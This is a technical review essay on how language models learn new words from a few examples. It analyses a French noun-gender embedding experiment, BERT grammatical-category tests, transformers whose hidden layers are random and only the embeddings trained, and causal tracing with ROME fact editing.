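The embedding of *le* may have changed simply because the transformer gave *le* a high probability where another word appeared. After *je vois*, an article is a likely continuation, and *le* is one of the likeliest. If the sentence continues with *la* or *l'*, the update moves the embedding of *le* away from the hidden state, regardless of what the transformer has learned about the noun. This would explain why the embedding changed after training on sentences that did not contain *le*. Sukumaran and colleagues did not test this explanation.

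Repetition strengthens the effect. All the learning sentences in Condition C begin with *je vois l'*, so the model is in the same state after each *je vois* and gives *le* the same probability. An update on ten sentences therefore adds the same change to the row for *le* ten times, while an adjective such as *noire* ("black") occurs in only one sentence. With the numbers above, *le* would change by about 1.5, and the output part of the adjective's change would be about 0.5, given a state of length 1. The embedding of an absent word can thus change more than those of the words present if the model gives the absent word a high probability in every sentence.

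When there are few learning sentences, a top-ten list also gives more prominence to words that don't appear in them. *Je vois la [noun]* has five different tokens, including the end-of-sentence token. If it is the only learning sentence, at least five of the ten largest changes must belong to words that are not in it. *Le* is one of these words, and the size of its change needs more explanation than its presence on the list.

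Percentages complicate the ranking further if they are relative to the length of each word's own row, because the same change then counts for more in a short row. Lopardo and colleagues found that in a tied OLMo-1B model, rows were longer for more frequent words up to about 10,000 occurrences, then shorter again for the most frequent. The new noun's row is probably short, because averaging two vectors that point in different directions gives a shorter one. If the two source rows had equal length and were at right angles, their average would be about 29% shorter than either.

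The optimiser also affects how much each embedding changes. The few-shot updates used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which keeps the proportions given by the formula. Adam, the optimiser most often used for large models, rescales each number's step by the recent size of its gradient. According to Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk's equations, Adam's first step changes every number by about the learning rate, unless its gradient is extremely small. A list of the largest absolute changes after that step would be almost useless for identifying which words the sentence concerned.

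The explanation still has to account for *la*. When a sentence contains neither *le* nor *la*, their rows move in the same direction at each position because they share the same state, and the sizes of the two changes are proportional to the words' probabilities. Conditions C and D are the best cases to check because their learning sentences contain neither article. If *le* changed much more than *la* in these conditions, the transformer must have given *le* a much higher probability at one or more positions.

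That is possible even though *la* is slightly more common overall. French dates take *le*, as in *le 3 mai*, and they are frequent in Wikipedia and can follow many kinds of phrase. *Le* is also a pronoun that can stand for a whole clause, as in *je le sais* ("I know it"), so it may be more likely than *la* directly after *je*. A masculine default would also make *le* more likely. But if the transformer gave the two articles similar probabilities throughout the learning sentences, this explanation would fail unless their rows differed greatly in length.

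The explanation must also account for why the LSTM shows no such change, since the output part works the same way in both models. The learning rate can't be the reason, because in a single SGD step it multiplies every row's change by the same factor and so doesn't affect their order. The LSTM may have given *le* a lower probability, or *le* may have fallen just outside its top ten.

The directions of the final states may also matter. If the states at different positions point in similar directions, the pushes on *le* add up; otherwise, they partly cancel. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) found that in the last layer of GPT-2, a transformer, the vectors of two words were almost parallel on average. But it also found that vectors crowded into a narrow cone in ELMo, a model built from LSTMs, though less extremely. And Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trace a related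 crowding, in the embedding rows, to Adam, which Sukumaran and colleagues did not use for the transformer they selected. Testing this explanation would require measuring the final states of the French models directly.

A few measurements on the existing models would settle most of this. The probabilities of *le* and *la* at each position would show whether the predicted changes match the observed ones. The embeddings of other likely continuations, such as *les* and *un*, should also have moved, roughly in proportion to their probabilities. The direction of the change would be more informative. In Conditions C and D, the feminine and masculine versions of a learning sentence are identical up to the adjective or participle, so *le* should move in nearly the same way in both if the preceding words cause the change. If *le* moved along the gender direction, and in opposite ways for the two genders,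 that would support the researchers' view that the transformer adjusts articles when it learns about nouns.

The broader idea that embeddings reflect which words occur together does not depend on whether the row for *le* changed during the few-shot update. Learning to predict nouns after articles would group the nouns by gender either way.

### The noun's movement along the gender direction

The change in the new noun's own embedding was more informative. Sukumaran and colleagues defined a gender direction for each new noun as the difference between the embeddings of its two source nouns, then measured how far the update moved the noun along that direction. The movement was consistently negative after feminine learning sentences, consistently positive after masculine ones, and near zero in a gender-neutral control.

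This direction, the difference between *bracelet* and *bague*, reflects gender but also the difference in meaning between a bracelet and a ring, and how often each word occurs. But the feminine and masculine learning sentences differ only in their gender marking, so the change of sign must come from the marking. In the control, where the sentence gives no clue to gender, the row does not move towards either source noun.

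For Conditions A and B, the gradient predicts the sign. Ignoring the factor $1 - p$, which is close to 1, the output part moves the noun's row by $\eta h$, where *h* is the state after *la*. Taking the product with the gender direction gives

$$\eta\, h \cdot (e_{\text{bracelet}} - e_{\text{bague}}) \;=\; \eta\, \log \frac{p(\textit{bracelet} \mid \textit{la})}{p(\textit{bague} \mid \textit{la})}$$

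because each row's product with the state is that word's score, and the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If the model considers *bague* 20 times as likely as *bracelet* after *la*, the logarithm is about −3.0 and the product is −1.5 at a learning rate of 0.5. Dividing by the length of the gender direction gives the distance moved and leaves the sign unchanged.

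So in these two conditions the noun moves in the feminine direction whenever the model already associates *la* more strongly with *bague* than with *bracelet*. The negative sign confirms that the update works as expected, but the sign would be the same if the noun's position on this axis had no effect on which adjective the hidden layers select. Only the accuracy on the test sentences shows that the movement changes agreement.

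The sign of the noun's movement is more informative in Conditions C and D. The noun follows *je vois l'* in both the feminine and the masculine version, so the output part at that point is the same. If the noun still moves in opposite directions in the two versions, the difference must come almost entirely from the input part, through the frozen layers that connect the noun to the adjective. This would be evidence that those layers respond to the noun's position along the gender direction.

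A single pair of nouns gives a noisy axis, so comparing the new row with many known words would be more reliable. *How Abstract Is Linguistic Generalization in Large Language Models?* (2023) trained only the embeddings of new tokens in English models, then measured their cosine similarity to groups of known words. Cosine similarity depends only on a row's direction, not its length. The equivalent for French would be to check whether the new noun moves towards feminine nouns in general or only towards *bague*.

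### What weight tying contributes

In Conditions A and B, the new noun is the last word of the learning sentence, followed only by the end-of-sentence token. The input part of the noun's gradient therefore comes from a single prediction, that the sentence is over. A sentence can end as easily after a feminine noun as after a masculine one, and no adjective or participle follows that would have to agree with the noun. The prediction may still carry a faint gender signal, because the state after the noun also depends on the article.

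The gender signal therefore reaches the noun's row mainly through the output part, which trains the model to produce the noun after *la*. The test measures whether the model chooses *verte* after reading the noun. The training helps on this test because the model uses the same row to score the noun and to read it. A row that matches the model's state after *la* resembles the rows of other feminine nouns, and the frozen layers already predict feminine adjectives after those nouns.

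An untied model should therefore learn much less in Conditions A and B. The sentence *j'ai vu la [noun]* would move the noun's output row in the feminine direction but give its input row hardly any gender signal. The model would become more likely to write the noun after *la* than after *le*, but its preference for *verte* after the noun would barely increase. This is a deduction from the gradient, not an experimental result.

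Conditions C and D should depend less on tying. In *je vois l'[noun] noire*, the model predicts *noire* from a state that depends on the noun's input row. The error in that prediction passes back through the frozen layers and changes the row to make *noire* more likely. This happens with or without tying, so an untied model should still learn from adjectives and participles, though perhaps at a different rate.

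Even in Conditions A and B, an untied model could appear to learn a little about the new noun. When it learns to predict *la* after *je vois*, the error also changes the input rows for *je* and *vois*, so that these words make a feminine article more likely. The same words occur in test sentences, where they could bias the model slightly towards feminine forms. This bias would affect other nouns in those sentences too, so it would not be knowledge about the new noun.

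Teaching new nouns to both tied and untied models would be an easy way to test the deduction. Sukumaran and colleagues trained five untied and three tied LSTMs on French Wikipedia for their 2025 study of hidden units, with the same number of layers and hidden units as before. A simpler test would use only the original tied models and leave out the output part when updating the noun's row. If the deduction is right, accuracy in Conditions A and B should then stay close to its starting level, while most of the learning in C and D should remain.

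The answer also matters for larger models, which often have untied embeddings. If the deduction is right, training only the input embeddings of such a model would be a poor way to teach it a noun's gender from an article, unless something later in the sentence also depended on the gender.

The two routes may also help explain why both models learned masculine gender better than feminine in Conditions A and B but not in C and D. In A and B, the noun's embedding moves nearly the full step towards the state after *la* or *le*. The step is not adjusted for gender, although the frozen layers may need a larger change to favour feminine forms.

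In C and D, the signal starts from an error. When the correct word is *noire*, the pull on the final state is the row for *noire* minus the average of all words' rows, weighted by the probabilities the model assigned them. Suppose *noire* has a gender value of −1 and *noir* +1, and this average is +0.2 because of a masculine default. A feminine sentence then pulls with a strength of 1.2 and a masculine one with 0.8, which partly corrects the default.

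This is again only a deduction. The correction could be small in the real models, since many likely words after a noun have no gender. But it predicts the observed pattern, and measuring the gender value of the expected words would show whether the effect is large enough to explain that pattern.

### Controls that would separate the rows

The update changed the whole embedding matrix, so its success does not show that the change to the new noun's row was responsible. Sukumaran and colleagues list four further experiments: updating only the noun's row, updating only other parts of the embedding space, freezing the embedding layer while training everything else, and updating the whole model. The table shows what each result would suggest.

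| What the update changes | If accuracy is about as high as before | If accuracy is clearly lower |
|---|---|---|
| The noun's row only | The noun's row is enough, and the other changes were side effects | Changes to other words' rows contributed |
| All embedding rows except the noun's | The other words now favour one gender, whichever noun appears | The noun's row is needed when only embeddings can change |
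| Everything except the embeddings | The hidden layers can also learn the gender of a noun, so a change to the embeddings is not necessary | A brief update works better through the embeddings |
| The whole model | Changing the hidden layers adds little, though they may share the work | The extra changes interfere with learning |

Updating only the noun's row is the most important of these, and it is also the established method. *Investigating Novel Verb Learning in BERT* (2020) trained only the weights added for each new word, an embedding and an output unit. Kim and Smolensky, whose 2021 study is the model for the French one, trained only the new tokens' embeddings, according to *Abstraction via exemplars?* (2023). The French experiment was less strict because it also let the rows of articles, verbs and adjectives change.

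The difference could matter most in Condition C, where every learning sentence begins with *je vois l'*, as does the example test sentence. Learning to predict *noire* changes the input rows for *je*, *vois* and *l'* as well as the noun's row. Those changes might make feminine forms such as *laquelle* likelier after *je vois l'[noun] sur*, whatever the noun. This could explain some of the high accuracy in Conditions C and D, but the published results do not show how much.

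Updating every embedding row except the noun's would measure the effect of a general shift towards one gender. With the hidden layers frozen and the noun's row unchanged, the model could not learn anything about that noun in particular, so any gain would have to come from that shift.

Known nouns would be a poor test for such a shift, because a small shift could move a new noun, which starts close to the boundary, across it while leaving *table* and *lit* ("bed") on their own sides. A better test would be to take several new nouns with averaged embeddings, teach the model the gender of one, and check whether the others change as well.

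Freezing the embeddings and training the rest of the model would test whether the embedding layer is necessary. The result would depend on the learning rate. The hidden layers contain many weights that affect every sentence, so a rate that suits the embeddings could be much too high or too low for the hidden layers. A fair comparison would try a range of rates and measure the effect on other nouns each time. If the hidden layers learned the new noun's gender only by disturbing known nouns, training them would not be an equal alternative to changing one embedding row. Drechsel and colleagues found such spillover when they changed German articles.

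The researchers could learn more from updating the whole model if they then restored the original embeddings and kept the new hidden layers, or did the reverse. If the noun kept its new gender only with the new embeddings, the update would have stored the information there even though the hidden layers were free to change. If the noun kept its new gender with either the new embeddings or the new hidden layers alone, the update would have stored enough information for the task in both.

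## Experiments that train only the new word's own embedding

The French experiment updated the whole embedding matrix, so changes to the rows for words such as *je* and *vois* may have contributed to its results. Other experiments train only the new word's row, so anything the model learns must come from changes to that row.

### From a new input to a new word

Lampinen and McClelland (2017), in *One-shot and Few-shot Learning of Word Embeddings*, trace the method to work that David Rumelhart and Peter Todd published in 1993. Rumelhart and Todd used a small network that predicted the properties of concepts. Each concept had its own input unit, and the weights from that unit to the first hidden layer served as the concept's embedding, because switching the unit on passed exactly those numbers into the network. To teach the network a new concept, they added an input unit, froze all the existing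 weights and trained only the new unit's weights by gradient descent. The network then generalised sensibly about the new concept. For example, a network taught that a new animal is a bird might also predict that it has wings.

Researchers freeze the other weights to avoid catastrophic interference, in which a network that trains all its weights on a few examples of one thing can lose much of what it had learned before. Lampinen and McClelland wanted to add words to a language model without this damage. Their model was an LSTM with two layers of 1,500 units and separate input and output embeddings. They chose a word that occurred 20 times in the training text, removed those sentences and trained the model on the rest. Then they taught it the word using one to ten of the removed sentences and tested it on ten others. They trained only the new word's row in each embedding and its bias, a number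 added to the word's score in every context. Training took 100 passes over the sentences at a learning rate of 0.01.

They compared three starting points for the new rows: zeros, the rows of a token that never appeared in the training text, and the average of the rows for the other words in the sentence. With one training sentence, the starting point made a large difference, and the average worked best. With ten sentences, all three did about equally well. Training from the average lowered perplexity on the test sentences by up to 33%. In a larger test with 100 other words, this method did as well, on average, as a model whose ordinary training had included the words.

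Freezing did not completely prevent interference. After ten learning sentences, perplexity on ordinary text was up to 1% worse. In text without the new word, the frozen layers compute the same outputs as before, so the harm must come from the new word's output row and bias, which take probability away from the correct words. Every learning sentence contained the new word, which made it seem far more common than it is. When Lampinen and McClelland mixed in 100 sentences from the original text, perplexity rose by at most 0.06%. Even then, in unrelated sentences, the model gave the new word about 70 times as much probability as a model that had learned it in ordinary training.

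Most of the improvement came from the output row. Training the input row alone achieved almost nothing after one sentence and helped only a little after ten. The model learned mainly where the new word belongs, and much less about what follows it. This fits the prediction that an untied French model would learn little about agreement from *la* and a new noun, because choosing *verte* after the noun depends on the input row. The support is weak, though, because perplexity averages over all the words in a sentence and could hide a real improvement on one adjective.

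The new rows also differed from those that ordinary training produces. Lampinen and McClelland measured how similar each new output row was to every other word's output row, then compared these patterns across runs. A word's pattern was almost the same across separate runs of ordinary training (an average correlation of 0.93) and across separate few-shot runs with ten sentences (0.97), but the few-shot patterns were mostly unrelated to the ordinary ones. A row that works well after a few sentences may be a poor guide to how the model represents the words it had already learned.

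### Two new words for BERT

In *Testing for Grammatical Category Abstraction in Neural Language Models* (2021), Kim and Smolensky used the method to test whether a model has categories such as noun and verb. They chose BERT-large, a transformer that fills in a missing word using the words on both sides of the gap. They used two of the 1,000 unused tokens in BERT's vocabulary as the new words and froze everything except those two tokens' embeddings.

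Each new word appeared in one learning sentence that showed its category. For a noun and a verb, the sentences were *A w1 needs two people* and *She w2 at the group*. The two sentences had the same number of words, with the new word in the same position. BERT then had to choose between the new words in other sentences. In *The colonel ___ us to a hotel*, for example, it should prefer *w2*. Each pair of categories had 400 test sentences, and the researchers used half of them to decide which stage of training to keep.

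BERT distinguished new nouns from new verbs with 88.1% accuracy, but new nouns from new adverbs with only 67.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. With adjectives and adverbs, it chose the new adverb in 81.8% of adverb contexts but the new adjective in only 60.6% of adjective contexts, so it could distinguish the two but was also biased towards the adverb. The average accuracies changed when Kim and Smolensky repeated the experiment with four other choices of unused tokens, so the random starting values also affected the results.

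In this test, BERT had to produce the new word, whereas the French models had to read the new noun and choose the form of another word. The BERT results therefore show that a model can learn where a new word fits, but give little evidence of how the word would affect the rest of a sentence.

### One known word or a whole category?

Kim and Smolensky point out that success on their test is necessary for abstraction but not sufficient. A new word's embedding could end up beside that of a single known word, say *dog*, and the new word could behave like a noun because *dog* does. The model would be relying on an analogy with one example, not on anything that nouns have in common. They suggest checking whether similar results come from a whole region of embeddings or only from a single point.

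The same worry applies to the new French nouns, which could become feminine by resembling a single source noun such as *bague*.

Kim and Kanishka Misra followed up on this suggestion in *Abstraction via exemplars?*. They reduced BERT's embeddings to two dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. In these two dimensions, the new words moved during training towards 500 known words of the right category, wherever they had started.

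They then made embeddings without training. For each category, they picked 20 random points in the region of the map where known nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs lay, and converted these points back into full embeddings. The table compares the accuracy of these untrained embeddings with that of the embeddings Kim and Smolensky had trained.

| Categories | Trained on one sentence per word | Placed in the right region, no training |
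|---|---|---|
| Noun and verb | 88.1% | 81% |
| Noun and adjective | 83.1% | 80% |
| Noun and adverb | 67.3% | 89% |
| Verb and adjective | 87.3% | 70% |
| Verb and adverb | 78.7% | 87% |
| Adjective and adverb | 71.2% | 93% |

Whole regions of embeddings therefore produce the right behaviour, so a new word's embedding doesn't need to match a known word's. The comparison also suggests why adverbs did badly in the original experiment. BERT can distinguish a new adverb from a new noun when the adverb's embedding is in the right region, but training on a single sentence often failed to move it there.

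This is stronger evidence against reliance on a single known word than it is for abstraction. A random point in the noun region is close to many nouns, so the model could still be relying on the point's resemblance to them. The map also shows only two dimensions, so embeddings that look close together on it may be far apart in the others.

Studdiford and Misra extended this work to grammatical number and to the hidden layers. In their experiment with invented creatures, they measured how each new noun moved along the line from the average of 500 plural nouns to the average of their singular forms. New singular nouns moved towards the singular end and new plural nouns towards the plural end, even when only pictures had shown whether a noun was singular or plural.

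Before adding the new words, the researchers had also searched the models for a representation of grammatical number. One of their four methods finds a direction in the hidden layers that encodes number. Copying the value along this direction from a plural sentence into a singular one makes the model more likely to predict a plural verb. The researchers found these directions using only known nouns, then applied the same interventions to sentences with the new nouns. The interventions generally still worked, with no significant difference between nouns learned from pictures and nouns learned from text.

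This is better evidence than movement on a map, because it suggests the new embeddings feed into the same process that handles known nouns. Accuracy was still lower for the new nouns than for real ones. In the smaller model, accuracy for nouns taught from pictures was 74.4% with the original creature, 69.5% with pink blobs and 67.4% with another creature.

### Stored examples and abstract categories

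These experiments bear on a dispute about human language. In 2020, the psychologist Ben Ambridge argued that people store examples of language they have heard and handle new sentences by analogy, rather than storing abstract categories such as "noun". As Studdiford and Misra recount, critics replied that this account has to explain how people decide which examples are similar, and that judging similarity probably requires abstraction. The title of Ambridge's reply included the words "You're all right, and I've changed my mind".

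Language models suggest a position between the two. Nobody builds the category "noun" into them, and they don't store every training sentence separately. *Abstraction via exemplars?* argues that their weights hold a compressed summary of many examples, from which category-like behaviour emerges. In this view, the region of noun embeddings both records how individual nouns occur in text and serves as a category the model can use.

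Another approach is to see what a model learns first. If categories build up slowly from individual words, word-specific behaviour should appear before category-wide behaviour. Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, tracked GPT-2 small through training and found that category-wide behaviour came first. But according to the subtitle of *Exemplars in Disguise* (2026), "pure exemplar models mimic abstraction-first learning". If a system that stores only examples can produce the same order, the order of learning cannot settle the dispute.

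Misra and Kim (2024), in *A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models*, tested whether a verb learned in one construction transfers to another. They trained small transformers on speech addressed to children, then added an invented verb, *pilked*, with a random embedding. They trained only that embedding on one sentence, preceded by a short introduction. The sentence used one of two constructions, as in *She pilked me the ball* or *She pilked the ball to me*, and they tested the verb in the other one.

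The models extended the verb more readily from the first construction to the second than the other way round, as children had in an earlier study. In another test, models that learned the verb from a sentence with *to* assigned higher probability to new sentences like *She pilked me the ball* than models that learned it from a sentence of that same type. This pattern also matched results with children. A model that only linked the verb to the construction it had seen should have done the reverse.

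The models also generalized the verb more when the learning sentence followed the usual English preference for putting short phrases, pronouns and already mentioned people or things first. Few-shot experiments usually count learning sentences, which leaves out part of what determines how well a word is learned.

This evidence counts against the simplest kind of copying, in which a new word takes on the behaviour of one known word or one sentence, but it does not show that the models store categories separately from examples. A summary of thousands of sentences could also link the two constructions, since many English verbs occur in both. Distinguishing a rich store of examples from an abstract category would require a case where they predict different behaviour, such as a new noun whose nearest neighbours are all exceptions to a general rule.

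### Why French gender took only one step

Sukumaran and colleagues contrasted their single gradient step with the many iterations BERT had needed, but the experiments differed in several ways that could affect this comparison.

| Models | Rows free to change | Starting values | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| English LSTM (2017) | the new word's input and output rows | zeros, an unused token or an average of words in the sentence | 100 passes over 1–10 sentences |
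| BERT (2021) | the two new words' rows | random unused tokens | up to 70 passes over 2 sentences |
| Models of child-directed speech (2024) | the new verb's row | random | a fixed number of steps on 1 sentence |
| Models with pictures and text (2026) | the two new nouns' rows | random, centred on the average noun | up to 20 passes over 30 examples |
| French models (2024) | all rows | average of two nouns of opposite gender | 1 step on 1–10 sentences |

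The starting values are probably the main reason for the gap. The French nouns started close to the boundary between the genders, whereas BERT had to learn a category for each new word from scratch.

*Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) reports that, in a transformer model of early word learning, new nouns with untrained embeddings produced almost identical hidden states. Their cosine similarity was about 0.999, compared with 0.728 for trained nouns. Giving the new nouns the embeddings of trained nouns lowered the similarity to 0.735, so the frozen layers could handle the new nouns normally once they had useful embeddings.

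An unused token may be an even worse starting point than random numbers. BERT uses the same matrix for input embeddings and output predictions, so training should have pushed the unused rows away from the model's final hidden states, although Kim and Smolensky describe these rows as random and unchanged by training. *Token Distillation* (2025), which presents a method for adding tokens to a model, notes the same effect for new tokens. BERT may have had to undo some of this shift before it could learn where a new word belongs.

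The French models may also have learned faster because their other rows could change, though Sukumaran and colleagues did not measure by how much.

The number of passes is harder to interpret. Kim and Smolensky trained for 70 passes and kept the stage with the best results, which came after 51 passes on average, but BERT may have been nearly as accurate much earlier. The learning rate was 5, about 100,000 times the usual rate for fine-tuning BERT, so small steps don't explain the slow learning. With the AdamW optimiser they used, the first step would change each number in an embedding, which normally starts around 0.02, by about 5. Steps this large can easily overshoot, so some of the 51 passes may have gone into correcting earlier ones.

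The French learning rates are on a different scale because those updates used plain gradient descent. Comparing 51 passes with one step is therefore a very poor way to judge which model learns faster from the same evidence.

A direct test would be to swap the starting values. A researcher could start a new word's embedding in BERT halfway between those of a noun and a verb, and start a new noun's embedding in a French model from random numbers. If BERT then learned in a few steps and the French model needed many, the starting values would explain most of the gap.

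### A faster result from ordinary fine-tuning

One earlier experiment seems to show that BERT can learn a new noun much faster. In *Word Frequency Does Not Predict Grammatical Knowledge in Language Models*, Yu, Sie and colleagues (2020) taught BERT and GPT-2 two new nouns, the singular *wug* and the plural *wuz*. They used five sentences for each kind of evidence, with four passes for BERT and two for GPT-2. After training on sentences such as *The wug is* or *The wuz are* followed by an adjective, both models handled the new nouns about as well as real ones in tests of verb agreement and of pronouns such as *himself* and *themselves*.

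However, Yu and colleagues say only that they fine-tuned the language model and don't mention freezing any weights. Fine-tuning normally updates the whole model, so the hidden layers probably changed along with the embeddings. The result shows that a few sentences can teach a model whether a new noun is singular or plural, but not that the noun's embedding alone can hold what the model learned. It also doesn't show whether BERT learned faster because more of its weights could change.

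Their result on word frequency does not depend on this question, because it concerns nouns the models already knew. Frequency explained at most 0.1% of the differences in how well the models handled these nouns, even though some were more than 10,000 times as common as others. This fits the idea that a model needs few examples to learn whether a noun is singular or plural, but it does not explain why the models handled some nouns better than others.

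Learning from meaning alone was less successful. Training on sentences such as *The wuz gathered quietly*, which imply a plural without showing a plural verb, improved the models' choice of pronouns but barely changed their verb agreement. Studdiford and Misra's models did learn verb agreement from pictures, with far more training and with only the new embeddings updated. The contrast shows that changing more of a model doesn't guarantee better generalisation, but the two experiments used different models and tests, so it doesn't show that models learn number better from pictures than from words.

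## Does a successful update show where information is stored?

In their introduction, Sukumaran and colleagues write that information about gender is "encoded in the representation layers" of their models and that few-shot updates can change it. Their main evidence for that location is that updating the embeddings worked. Two other experiments show how such evidence can mislead. In one, training the embeddings worked even though the hidden layers had never learned anything. In the other, researchers could rewrite facts in layers where the facts did not appear to be stored.

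### Trained embeddings around a random network

Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, built transformers with two hidden layers, filled those layers with random numbers and never trained them. They trained only the input embeddings, including a vector for each position in the text, and the separate output rows. They tested these networks on four tasks:

- **Modular addition:** add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 199.
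- **Needle in a haystack:** read up to 30 markers, each followed by a value, as in *a 1 b 2 c 3*, then give the value that followed a particular marker.
- **Decimal addition:** add two ten-digit numbers.
- **Parenthesis balancing:** decide whether a string of up to 60 parentheses is balanced.

The table gives the median accuracy on new examples over ten runs, for networks that represent each token by 1,024 numbers.

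| Task | Whole network trained | Input and output layers trained | Input layer only | Output layer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100% | 100% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Needle in a haystack | 100% | 100% | 100% | 17.7% |
| Decimal addition | 100% | 100% | 100% | 27.3% |
| Parenthesis balancing | 92.3% | 100% | 100% | 92.3% |

The random networks solved every task when both outer layers were trained. For parenthesis balancing, this meant training about 90,000 weights and leaving 25 million random. Training only the input embeddings was enough for three tasks. On modular addition, it gave 68.3% accuracy on the training examples but almost zero on new ones, so the network had memorised sums without learning to add. Training only the output rows never reached full accuracy.

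Modular addition shows how embeddings can make a random network useful. The trained embeddings placed the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock with 199 positions. Adding two angles gives the right remainder, so 150 plus 60 goes past the top and ends at 11. Because the embeddings supply this arrangement, the random layers only have to mix the two inputs so that the output rows can recover the combined angle. Networks in which every layer is trained often arrange numbers the same way.

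Zhong and Andreas call the general explanation subspace selection. A wide random network responds to its inputs in many arbitrary ways. Training the embeddings confines the inputs to a few directions, a subspace, in which the network's response happens to be the required computation. In modular addition, ten directions accounted for 64% of the variation in the random network's first hidden layer, compared with 22% in a fully trained one. The ten most variable individual units accounted for only about 3%, so the computation was spread over many units, and looking for a few important ones would not have found it.

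The explanation implies that random networks should succeed only at computations that need few dimensions. Two results support this. Random networks with 16 numbers per token did badly, scoring 1.3% on modular addition. When Zhong and Andreas trained the outer layers of a random network with 512 numbers per token to imitate smaller transformers, errors rose sharply once the smaller transformer used more than about 12 numbers per token.

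Genewein and colleagues found with coin flips that the frozen layers need not have learned the task, and these results show the same for addition and lookup. But in this case, everything the network learned must be in the embeddings and output rows, because the hidden layers are random.

### How much the embeddings can memorise

The same networks were poor at memorising arbitrary facts. Zhong and Andreas assigned a random answer from 1 to 512 to each of the 262,144 pairs of numbers in that range. No rule connects a pair to its answer, so the network has to store each answer. Each takes 9 bits, because there are 512 = 2⁹ possibilities.

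| | Whole network trained | Input and output layers trained |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs recalled | 80.5% | 4.5% |
| Trainable weights | 659,584 | 262,784 |
| Bits stored per trainable weight | 2.9 | 0.4 |

The network with random hidden layers also had fewer weights to train. But at 2.9 bits per weight it would still have recalled about 32% of the pairs, so having fewer weights explains only part of the gap.

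Together, the experiments show that a successful update can rely on frozen layers for a computation they never learned, such as addition, provided the inputs arrive in a suitable form. The trained weights have to hold any arbitrary association, because random layers can't supply it. Zhong and Andreas conclude from the memorisation task that input embeddings can hold much of a model's "knowledge". That reading is generous, because the network failed to recall 95% of what it was trained on.

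The memorisation task is also harder for embeddings than learning facts about single words. Each answer depends on a pair of numbers, and each number occurs in hundreds of pairs, so a number's row can't just record one answer. The random layers have to combine the two rows into a sufficiently different state for each pair. A noun's gender, by contrast, depends on one word, which has its own row. The figure of 0.4 bits per weight therefore probably understates how much a row can hold about its own word.

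### Gender needs one bit, agreement needs a computation

French has two genders, so a noun's gender is at most one bit of information. In the French transformer, each embedding row has 768 numbers. Even at 0.4 bits per number, a row could hold about 300 bits, far more than are needed to store gender.

The hidden layers also have room for gender information, so capacity isn't evidence for either location. If all 42,908 words in the vocabulary were nouns, their genders would take about 43,000 bits. At 2.9 bits per weight, that is about 15,000 weights, a tiny share of the roughly 85 million in the hidden layers of a standard transformer of this size.

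Agreement, by contrast, is a computation. Zhong and Andreas's results raise the possibility that random layers could do it well enough to pass the French test. Attention in an untrained transformer is close to an even average over the words so far. Suppose one number in each word's embedding row is −1 for feminine nouns, +1 for masculine nouns and 0 for everything else. After *je ne vois pas de table* ("I don't see a table"), the average over the six words is −1/6. The random layers would mix this number with others, but training could adjust the output rows of *vert* and *verte* ("green") so that their scores depend on it.

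This shortcut doesn't track which noun an adjective describes. It would work on the French test sentences because they have no second noun of the opposite gender. In *je ne vois pas de table près des lits* ("I don't see a table near the beds"), the feminine *table* and the masculine *lits* would cancel out, so the shortcut wouldn't favor either gender.

Sukumaran and colleagues did not include a random-network control. This control would have the same architecture as the French transformer but random hidden layers. Researchers would train only its embeddings on the same 80 million words, then test the known nouns and teach the new ones as before. If the control did almost as well as the original, the French test would provide little evidence about what the hidden layers had learned about agreement. If it failed, the trained layers would be contributing something that the architecture alone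 does not provide. Adding sentences with a second noun would make the comparison more informative.

An experiment by Zhong and Andreas suggests how such a control might perform. They trained the outer layers of random transformers on simple children's stories. The generated text was mostly grammatical and kept referring to the same character, but it contained errors such as *Max are very bad* and *Max were happy*. The best random network had a perplexity of about 14, compared with about 4 for a fully trained one. A random network can therefore learn a good deal of grammar through its embeddings, though its subject-verb agreement is still unreliable.

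A few differences limit the comparison. Zhong and Andreas used separate input and output layers, whereas the French models use one tied matrix for both, which gives training less freedom. They also say that random LSTMs do not have the same abilities, but their main comparison reports only fully trained LSTMs, so the argument applies mainly to the French transformer. Finally, they trained the embeddings on the needle task for 10,000 steps of 1,000 examples each, while the French update was one step on at most ten sentences, which is far too little to search for a new way of encoding French.

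### Finding a fact and rewriting it

The second case comes from research on facts, where two separate techniques make it possible to compare where information seems to be with where an update works. Researchers usually write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as the Space Needle, "is in the city of" and Seattle. A model that completes *The Space Needle is in the city of* with *Seattle* has the fact in some form. Causal tracing, which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, looks for the layers involved. It compares three runs of the model:

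1. In the clean run, the model reads the normal sentence, and the researchers save its internal values.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, so the model can no longer tell which building the sentence is about.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but copy saved values from the clean run into one place in the network, then let the model finish.

If the model answers *Seattle* again in the restored run, the restored values carried information about the answer. In an example from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, the probability of *Seattle* was 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted one. A restoration that brought it back to 0.50 would have recovered about 54% of the loss:

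$$\frac{P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{0.50 - 0.001}{0.923 - 0.001} \approx 0.54$$

This fraction is the tracing effect. Restoring one layer usually does little, so researchers restore several neighbouring layers at once, which makes the location less precise. On average, the effect is largest when they restore feed-forward networks in the early to middle layers, at the last token of the subject.

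The editing method ROME, from the same 2022 work, changes a fact there. A feed-forward network has two weight matrices. The first turns the model's state at the last subject token into a list of activations *k*, which works like a key for that subject. The second matrix, *W*, turns the key into an output *Wk*, which the model adds to its state. To move the Space Needle to Rome, ROME first searches for an output *v*\* that would make the model answer *Rome*. It then changes *W* so that the subject's key produces that output:

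$$\hat{W} = W + (v^* - Wk)\,\frac{(C^{-1}k)^\top}{(C^{-1}k)^\top k}$$

Multiplying the fraction by *k* gives 1, so the new matrix maps *k* to *Wk* + (*v*\* − *Wk*) = *v*\*. The matrix *C* summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text and helps keep the change from affecting other subjects.

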